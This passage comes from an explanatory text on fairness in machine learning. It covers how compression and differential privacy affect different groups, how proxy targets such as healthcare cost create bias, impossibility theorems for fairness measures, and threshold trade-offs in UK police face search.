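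The harm also depends on how engineers prune. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased. Its method chooses which weights to remove across the whole network and includes additional training.

Speech recognition provides a recent example. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a system that processes sound, and each time retrained the component that connects it to a language model. They measured the word error rate, which compares the number of mistakes with the number of words spoken:

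| Layers removed, out of 32 | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 points |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 points |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 points |

Removing two layers improved the average error rate but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers, who already had the highest rate. The team trained each version only once, so this rise could be due to the random seed, but the later rise is much too large for that. Even so, Black speakers' error rate stayed at about twice that of Asian speakers throughout, so pruning mostly multiplied an existing gap.

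Further training also helped the groups unequally. With ten layers removed, fine-tuning the language model reduced the error rate by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 points for Black speakers. In a second set of English recordings, pruning raised the average error immediately, and the error rate for speakers with Indian and South Asian accents stayed about 1.4 times the rate for speakers with American accents.

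### Quantised language models

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten language models with 50 quantised versions of them on 13 tests of social bias. On one test, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average score did not change significantly. An automatic classifier judged those answers, and it raised many false alarms on some other tests. On two multiple-choice tests that did not need the classifier, 13% to 14% of answers switched.

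Uncertain answers were the most likely to change, as the rounding explanation predicts. Between 10% and 20% of the least certain answers changed, depending on the test, while on most tests less than 2% of the most certain answers did. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Opposite changes for different groups can cancel out in the average. Across the quantised versions of one model with 14 billion parameters, biased answers fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. Hua and colleagues recommend 8-bit weights over 4-bit ones where possible, because average scores changed significantly in about 2% of comparisons with 8 bits and in 9% to 13% with 4 bits.

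*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that stronger quantisation usually made generated answers less fair, but using more bits did not always give a smaller gap. For one model, the gap in positive predictions was 6.1 points before quantisation. An 8-bit method raised it to 13.8, while the 4-bit version of the same method lowered it to 0.2.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the correct labels and from the teacher's probabilities for all the classes. Engineers first make these probabilities more even by dividing the raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$:

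$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the raw scores for three classes are 6, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 98%, 2% and 0.2% when $T=1$, but 63%, 23% and 14% when $T=4$. The higher temperature gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

*What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) compared students with same-size networks trained only on the labels. On ImageNet, distillation at temperature $T=10$ raised one network's average accuracy from 68.6% to 70.8% and significantly changed the relative accuracy of 408 of the 1,000 classes. Only 86 classes differed significantly between student and teacher at $T=10$, compared with 314 at $T=2$, so higher temperatures make the student's strengths and weaknesses more like the teacher's.

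That can help groups if the teacher is fairer. The researchers measured the gap between groups in true positive rates or false positive rates, whichever was larger. In hate speech detection, the gap between racial groups was 6.4 points for the small network trained on labels alone, 3.0 for the student at $T=9$ and 1.1 for the teacher. In smile detection, the gap between younger and older people was 6.1 points for the small network, 5.0 for the student at $T=10$ and 4.7 for the teacher. Distillation therefore made the small network fairer, but replacing the teacher with the student still widened both gaps. The improvement did not continue at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities are almost equal.

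### Checking groups after compression

Engineers therefore need to measure each group's errors again after compressing a model, and use the worst-off group's error rate to limit how much they compress it. Kolluri and colleagues treated an average word error rate of up to 40% as usable. With six layers removed, their system averaged 32.0%, but the rate for Black speakers was 42.8%.

If the data have no group labels, engineers can list the examples on which the original and compressed models disagree most often and ask an expert to inspect them. In the CelebA experiment, Hooker and colleagues found that people with underrepresented attributes made up a disproportionate share of such a list. They built the list from many training runs of each kind of model, and a list from a single pair of models would be less reliable.

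### How privacy protection silences rare examples

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible models, a private training method $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(D) \in O) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in O) + \delta$$

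A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, one person's record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways. It first shortens, or "clips", every example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $S$. It then adds random noise to the sum before dividing by the batch size $b$:

$$g = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

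Clipping has the greatest effect on examples that the model fits badly, because they have the longest gradients. Suppose a batch contains 98 examples from a common group and 2 from a rare one, and the groups depend on different weights. All the gradients within a group point the same way:

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the batch | 98 | 2 |
| Length of each gradient | 1 | 10 |
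| Sum before clipping | 98 | 20 |
| Sum after clipping to length 1 | 98 | 2 |
| Sum after adding noise | 98 ± 4 | 2 ± 4 |

The common group's push is about 5 times as strong as the rare group's before clipping and 49 times as strong afterwards. With noise of standard deviation 4, the rare group's weights move in the wrong direction in about 31% of steps. More steps would average out the noise, but each step uses up some of the privacy budget.

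In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network on handwritten digits after reducing the number of images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy protection, the network was 97% accurate on 8s and 99% on 2s. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 6.23$, it was 77% accurate on 8s and 98% on 2s.

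Clipping alone or noise alone gave 93% accuracy on 8s, so most of the loss came from combining them. With both, the average gradient for 8s was still about 110 long after 60 passes through the data, compared with 11 for the common digits. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy protection.

Privacy protection also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned people in gender classification, where the training set had 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. It did the same for tweets in African-American English, although that test was artificial because the researchers had added a telltale emoji to most tweets to speed up training. Group size was not the only factor, since in a test on wildlife photographs the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare.

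### Adaptive sampling and clipping

The usual ways of balancing data work poorly with DP-SGD. Multiplying a rare example's gradient by 10 achieves little if clipping then cuts it back to the same maximum length. Repeating the example gives one person's record more influence than the privacy calculation allows.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) introduces ASC, a method that instead changes the mix of examples in each batch. ASC regularly estimates each group's loss, with noise to protect privacy, and draws more examples from the groups with higher loss. Using a small group's records more often would weaken their protection, so ASC lowers that group's clipping limit until every group meets the same privacy bound. Each step then averages over more people from the rare group, so that group's contribution varies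 less between steps. The common group supplies fewer examples, and its higher clipping limit does not lengthen gradients that were already short.

The team compared methods at $\varepsilon = 1$, a much stricter setting than in the 2019 experiment. One of them, DPSGD-F, comes from earlier work, *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), and adjusts each group's clipping limit without changing the mix of the batch. These are worst-group accuracies:

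| Method | Digits, with few 8s | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 20.4% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| DPSGD-F | 5.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| DP-SGD with loss weights | 62.8% | 28.3% | 44.9% |
| ASC | 75.2% | 64.4% | 46.3% |

ASC also had the highest average accuracy across groups on all three datasets, so the worst-off group's gain did not lower the average. DPSGD-F did much better on the digits with weaker privacy protection, which is closer to how its developers had tested it.

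The 46.3% result for bank fraud is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Very small groups also remain a problem. Over a long training run, sampling a group twice as often means roughly halving its clipping limit, so the group's size caps its total influence.

ASC needs group labels during training, and its privacy guarantee does not hide which group a person belongs to. In the bank fraud test, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues defined the groups by age and by whether the application was fraudulent. The guarantee therefore covers the other details in an applicant's record, but not the fraud label.

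## How can the choice of what to predict make an accurate model unfair?

A model learns to predict its target variable, the quantity used as the label in its training data. Institutions often want to predict something they have no record of, such as how ill a patient is or how well an applicant would do a job, so they use a quantity they have recorded as a proxy label. If the proxy tracks what they want to predict better in one group than in another, a model can predict the proxy perfectly and still be unfair.

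### From an aim to a target

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how a team decides what to predict. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at an unnamed American company. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp's manager wanted to keep the dealers as customers by sending them better prospects.

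The team defined a good prospect as someone a dealer would finance, and planned to predict each dealer's decisions. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which the company had for about 10% of the people, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed, so the team chose to predict whether a score was above 500. The models did little better than random guessing on people near that line, and the company halted the project.

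Each target would have treated borrowers differently. Predicting dealers' decisions would have given most people a chance with some dealer, but repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past choices. The 500 cutoff would have excluded everyone below it, including people whom dealers used to finance, though it might have introduced dealers to borrowers they usually overlooked. The team chose based on what data it had and what more data would cost, and did not explicitly discuss the ethics.

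A group can gain or lose at every step:

- **The aim.** Some American universities use financial aid to raise revenue. One can split a $20,000 scholarship for a poor student into four discounts for wealthier students, who pay the rest of the tuition. Over four years it earns an extra $240,000.
- **The target.** An employer may define a good worker as one who is rarely late. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that poorer people may live further from work and arrive late more often because of traffic or poor public transport. Another target might serve the employer just as well with less disparity.
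- **The proxy.** The recorded quantity may be less accurate for one group, or harder to predict for it because of irreducible error.
- **The inputs and the people covered.** *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) counts both as part of formulating the problem. For example, a hospital that scores only last year's patients leaves out people who could not get an appointment.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compared what developers want to predict with what their systems actually predict:

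| System | Aim | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
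| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone judged the person to be at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs | Whether to offer extra care |

### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses. These tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them, which Wang and colleagues identify as ImpactPro, using its scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

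The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. As a prediction of cost it was well calibrated, but it was wrong about illness:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the threshold for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

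At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but travel, work and child care can still keep poorer people away from doctors. Mistrust and doctors' attitudes may also matter. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

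To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably not achieve this, because it would have to predict the illnesses, whereas the simulation used those that doctors recorded in the same year.

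Cost was an understandable choice, because the programme was partly meant to save money and an industry review of ten such algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the model, because cost reliably measures how much care people use.

### Why a perfect prediction keeps the gap

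In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people are equally ill, but the health system spends $2,000 per chronic condition on group A and $1,500 on group B.

| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Cost per person, A | Cost per person, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 5 | 100 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 1 | 800 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

A care programme has 200 places. If it chose people by need, it would take the 100 sickest people from group A and the 100 sickest from group B. If it chose those with the highest predicted cost, all 200 places would go to group A, even if the predictions were perfect, because people in A with five conditions cost more than people in B with six.

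This predictor makes no errors in either group, so the groups do not differ in noise, statistical bias or variance. A better network could not make it more accurate, and the groups are already the same size, so there is no imbalance to correct. More data would only bring an imperfect model closer to the same ranking.

A better network can even make the selection less fair. Let $h$ be a person's number of conditions and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the spending per condition in each group. If the inputs $x$ reveal $h$, the best prediction of cost is

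$$f^*(x) = h\,\big[P(A \mid x)\,r_A + P(B \mid x)\,r_B\big]$$

If the inputs contain no information about group membership, this equals $1,750 × $h$ for everyone, and the programme selects the right people. If they reveal the group, equally ill people in A and B get scores in the ratio 4 to 3. A network that gets better at inferring the group therefore predicts cost more accurately, but its scores become a less fair measure of need. Removing race from the inputs may not prevent this, since past spending can carry the same information.

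Experiments on medical images support the same conclusion. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a test in which researchers relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. For each combination of dataset and attribute, they trained ten classifiers on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested them all on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the groups were hard to tell apart in the images (an AUC below 0.9). Where the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group and stayed about the same for the other. Only the training labels differed between the two sets of classifiers, so the labels caused the extra gap in accuracy between the groups.

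More data from the affected group can also make a model less fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels affected the gap in true positive rates considerably more than underrepresentation did. When the labels were even mildly biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data was preferable to including it fully.

### What a different target achieved

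Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. These are the results for the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

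Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The resulting group also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so predicting illness is less useful to a health system that mainly wants to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

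Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, revisited this problem with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. They used it to estimate how many examples a model would need to learn each group's pattern. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 (0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). When the target was chronic conditions instead of total cost, the difference was not statistically significant.

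This suggests that high-risk Black and White patients resemble each other more under the second target. It does not show how many patients from each group a programme would select. The test needed only 1,024 patients, so a hospital could use it to compare targets before training a full model.

### Labels that record a human judgement

Arrest records depend on what the police notice as well as what people do. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence, and the police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group but 30% in the other. The arrest rates are then 6% and 3%, and a perfect predictor of arrest will rate the first group as twice as risky. Passi and Barocas point out that the test data usually come from the same records, so the evaluation will not reveal the mistake.

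Toxicity classifiers have a similar weakness, since they typically learn from people's ratings of comments. A rater who does not know a dialect may take a friendly phrase for an insult, and the network will learn to do the same. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that dialect may be the most important attribute to audit in these classifiers. Higher worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a benchmark for balancing methods, means closer agreement with the raters, who may be biased.

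A diagnosis in a medical record is also partly a judgement, because a doctor must first suspect the disease and test for it. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) used UK Biobank data to measure what doctors had missed, since the study tested every participant's blood at enrolment, regardless of symptoms. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes, and 62% of those with haemoglobin in the anaemic range had no record of anaemia.

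The team then trained models to identify people without a diagnosis who should be tested. Boosted decision trees trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal blood values than trees trained on blood test results. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting low haemoglobin at enrolment, so an engineer who used later diagnoses to choose between the models would have picked the wrong one.

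Missing labels can be more common in the advantaged group. Among people whose anaemia was initially unrecorded, doctors recorded it within five years more often in non-white than in white participants, a difference of 14 percentage points. The rate was also 11 points higher in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived. Differences in severity did not explain these gaps. Engineers therefore have to measure which group has more missing labels rather than infer it from social disadvantage.

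Sometimes the patient's own account is a better target than the expert's. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes work by Pierson and others, who trained a network on knee X-rays to predict patients' pain rather than the radiologist's arthritis grade. The training set covered 2,877 people, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted pain 61% better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity in pain. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades missed. The fivefold increase does not show that the network explained all of the disparity, although *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* credits it with eliminating racial disparities in X-ray assessment.

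### Outcomes missing for rejected people

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply, and 600 in each would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 600 |
| Received a loan | 500 | 100 |
| Repaid it | 450 | 90 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 90% | 90% |
| Share of reliable applicants who got a loan | 75% | 15% |

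The bank can calculate the repayment rate, which is equal across the groups, but not the last row, where the groups differ by 60 points. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a system trained to reduce the disparity among accepted people can learn to mask the true disparity. The bank could instead predict the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, but errors in those predictions distort the fairness estimate. It could also lend to a random sample of the people it would normally reject, which would produce real outcomes but also more defaults.

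Wang and colleagues found the same problem in deployed systems. Upstart has default data only for people who received loans, and HireVue, a hiring platform, trains its models on people whom companies have already hired. The Allegheny tool relies on records of public services, so it has little information about families who pay for private care.

Past treatment can also distort the outcomes that institutions do record. One algorithm for predicting hospital readmission learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care more often, and the better care had reduced their risk. If a hospital used the prediction to withhold that care, these patients could be at higher risk than predicted.

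### Should institutions automate these predictions at all?

Wang and colleagues argue that predictive models should not be used for some of these tasks unless their developers can justify that use. They call machine learning "predictive optimization" when it predicts a person's future to help decide how to treat that person. The definition excludes networks that detect existing tumours in scans. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail.

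Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws, including poor proxies and unrepresentative data. Another is that a good prediction may not indicate what to do. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave college, but extra tutoring will not help if the student is moving to another city. Supporters of predictive methods reply that some decisions need only a forecast, such as whether to carry an umbrella, which does not change the chance of rain. Wang and colleagues found no case this simple among the applications they analysed.

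Social outcomes are also hard to predict. They cite a study in which a linear model with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise, especially when a government imposes a burden on people who cannot go elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues report some evidence of every flaw in all eight systems, but for 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, the evidence is partial or circumstantial. They attribute this to secrecy and a lack of research. Their claim that the flaws are hard to fix by redesign also looks too strong for ImpactPro, one of the eight, because changing its prediction target removed most of the measured bias.

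The main objection is that the alternative, human decision-making, may be worse. Human decisions are inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and people seldom state what they are trying to achieve. An algorithm at least has an explicit target, which outsiders can criticise and developers can change. Obermeyer and colleagues' data give this objection some support. After doctors had reviewed the algorithm's recommendations, 19.2% of the patients in the care programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions 26.9%. The doctors corrected little of the bias, but they were working from the algorithm's scores, so the comparison does not show how they would have chosen without it.

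The comparison is harder in hiring, where interviews and software may both work poorly. Narayanan concedes that traditional interviews are not very effective, but he knows of no hiring software vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its scores predict job performance. Vendors do advertise audits for bias, but a tool that scores everyone at random could pass one.

Human judgement is one alternative to a predictive model. Wang and colleagues also suggest published eligibility rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative would cause serious harm. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for teams to discuss when deciding whether to build a model, including whether the predictive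 task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. CarCorp's team could have asked such questions each time it changed its target.

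## Which fairness requirement fits which task, and can several be met at once?

Even a model with the right target makes mistakes, and someone has to decide which kinds of mistake should be equally common in every group. A model usually can't equalise all of them, because when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect model that is equally precise for both must have unequal error rates.

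### Why equal precision forces unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this with a short identity. Take a group of $n$ people with a base rate of $p$. The model correctly flags $pn(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ people who have the outcome, where FNR is the false negative rate. It wrongly flags $(1-p)n\,\mathrm{FPR}$ people who don't, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, so the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is

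$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})} = \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}$$

Solving for the false positive rate gives

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Suppose precision is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, the false positive rates have to be 20% and 5%. With 1,000 people in each group, the same model passes on two measures and fails on three:

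| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | Yes |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% | Yes |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% | No |
| Positive predictions | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% | No |
| Accuracy | 800/1,000 = 80% | 920/1,000 = 92% | No |

Engineers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% and keep its precision at 80%, but the model would miss 80% of the people in that group who have the outcome. If they instead gave both groups a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, precision would be 94% in the first group and 80% in the second.

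Chouldechova applied the identity to COMPAS, using records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, because the false negative rate was also lower for Black defendants.

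### The same conflict without a threshold

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. They considered three requirements: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of people who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and the average score of people who don't have it is also the same in both groups. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

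The proof is short. Let $y$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $x$ the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p\,(1-y) = (1-p)\,x$$

If $y$ is below 1, then $p/(1-p) = x/(1-y)$. The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only other possibility is $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction.

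Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three requirements, but don't guarantee that a model will. In that case, a model could always meet them by giving everyone the average score, but that score would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to scores that people assign, too.

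Calibration also doesn't guarantee equal precision. A model calibrated for two groups can have different precision for each at a given threshold if the people above the threshold have higher average scores in one group than in the other.

### Which errors harm whom

Since a model usually can't meet every requirement, the choice should depend on what its errors do to people. Here "positive" means that the model finds a disease, predicts repayment, reports a matching face or labels a post abusive:

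| Task | A false positive harms | A false negative harms | Gap to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection | A healthy patient, through needless tests | An ill patient, who goes untreated | False negative rate |
| Lending | The lender, and a borrower who defaults | A reliable applicant, who gets no loan | False negative rate |
| Police face search | An innocent person in the database | Victims of a crime that stays unsolved | False positive rate |
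| Content moderation | The author of a harmless post | The people whom the abuse targets | Both, for different people |

For a dangerous disease, a missed diagnosis usually does more harm than an unnecessary second test. If doctors use the model's score to choose a treatment, it should also be calibrated. In lending, the false negative rate is the share of reliable applicants whom the bank turns down, and the bank cannot observe that share directly.

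Content moderation affects both the people who write posts and the people targeted by abusive ones. A platform therefore needs to measure the false positive rate for each group of authors and the false negative rate for each group of targets. A classifier could have the same false positive rate for every group of authors and still miss more of the abuse aimed at one group.

Demographic parity is missing from the table because it does not depend on whether predictions are correct. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify when predicting reoffending.

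The right fairness measure also depends on how an institution uses the score. American federal courts use a score called PCRA to decide which offenders get help to avoid reoffending. A high score brings a benefit, so a score that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. The reverse would be true if a judge used the same score to set bail.

The EU AI Act gives engineers little help in choosing a fairness measure. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness, although it requires documentation of how high-risk systems perform for specific groups. The paper offers a flowchart with twelve criteria for making the choice.

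### How a threshold changes the gap

Moving the decision threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, often by different amounts for different groups. Suppose a face recognition system gives every pair of photographs a similarity score. For photographs of two different people, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Any of these scores above the threshold is a false match.

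| Threshold | False matches, A | False matches, B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.49 points | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 0.02 points | 7.3 |

Raising the threshold narrows the difference but widens the ratio, so reporting only one figure can make the change look like progress or a setback, depending on which is chosen.

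The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures such gaps for algorithms from many developers. For the false match results in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets one threshold per algorithm, which gives 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. The tests compare good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST attributes gaps in false matches to a shift in one group's score distribution, as in the example above. Underrepresentation in the training data can cause such a shift. Missed matches depend more on how the photograph was taken, for example with poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height.

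False match rates can differ greatly between groups at the same threshold. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, quotes a NIST result in which one threshold falsely matched about 1 in 35 pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 and over, but 1 in 25,000 pairs of Polish men between 35 and 50.

Searching a database makes false matches more likely, because one search can involve many comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons and a false match rate of one in a million, about 10% of searches produce at least one false match. If the rate is ten in a million, about 63% do. Automated uses such as aircraft boarding therefore need a threshold that makes false matches rare, according to NIST, whereas police investigators can work through a ranked list of candidates.

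### Face search by UK police

British police compare faces from sources such as CCTV and phones with about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test that the government published that December. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm then in use, made by Cognitec. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of women and men and of Asian, Black and White people.

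In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false. In another 3,513 the volunteer was in it, so the algorithm should have found a match.

| Threshold | False matches: Asian | Black | White | Missed matches: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
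| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% |

As the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.85, the gap in false match rates between Black and White people fell from 39 percentage points to 0.6. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but a clear gap in missed matches had appeared. The ratio of the Black false match rate to the White rate rose from about 4 at 0.70 to more than 100 at 0.80. The ratio at 0.80 is unreliable because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the rate comes from a single volunteer.

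The group with the most errors also changed. At 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. At 0.90, the algorithm missed 17.0% of matches for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, although the difference between the sexes fell just short of statistical significance.

A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, but does not directly harm the person in the submitted photograph. The two usually belong to the same group, so who is harmed also depends on whose faces the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if the submitted photographs had the same mix of people as recent arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the top false matches, while Asian men made up 7% and would be 27%. These figures assume a database with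 equal numbers from each group, which a real police database is unlikely to have.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained about losing leads.

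We can't tell from that drop how many useful leads the police lost, because it combines correct and false matches. At a threshold of 0.85, the system still found 97.4% of the people in the database from the laboratory's clear photographs, but it would probably have done worse with blurred CCTV images. The authorities refused to tell the journalists which threshold they were using, but the Home Office reported that the operational setting found over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false matches was clear.

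### A better algorithm and its limits

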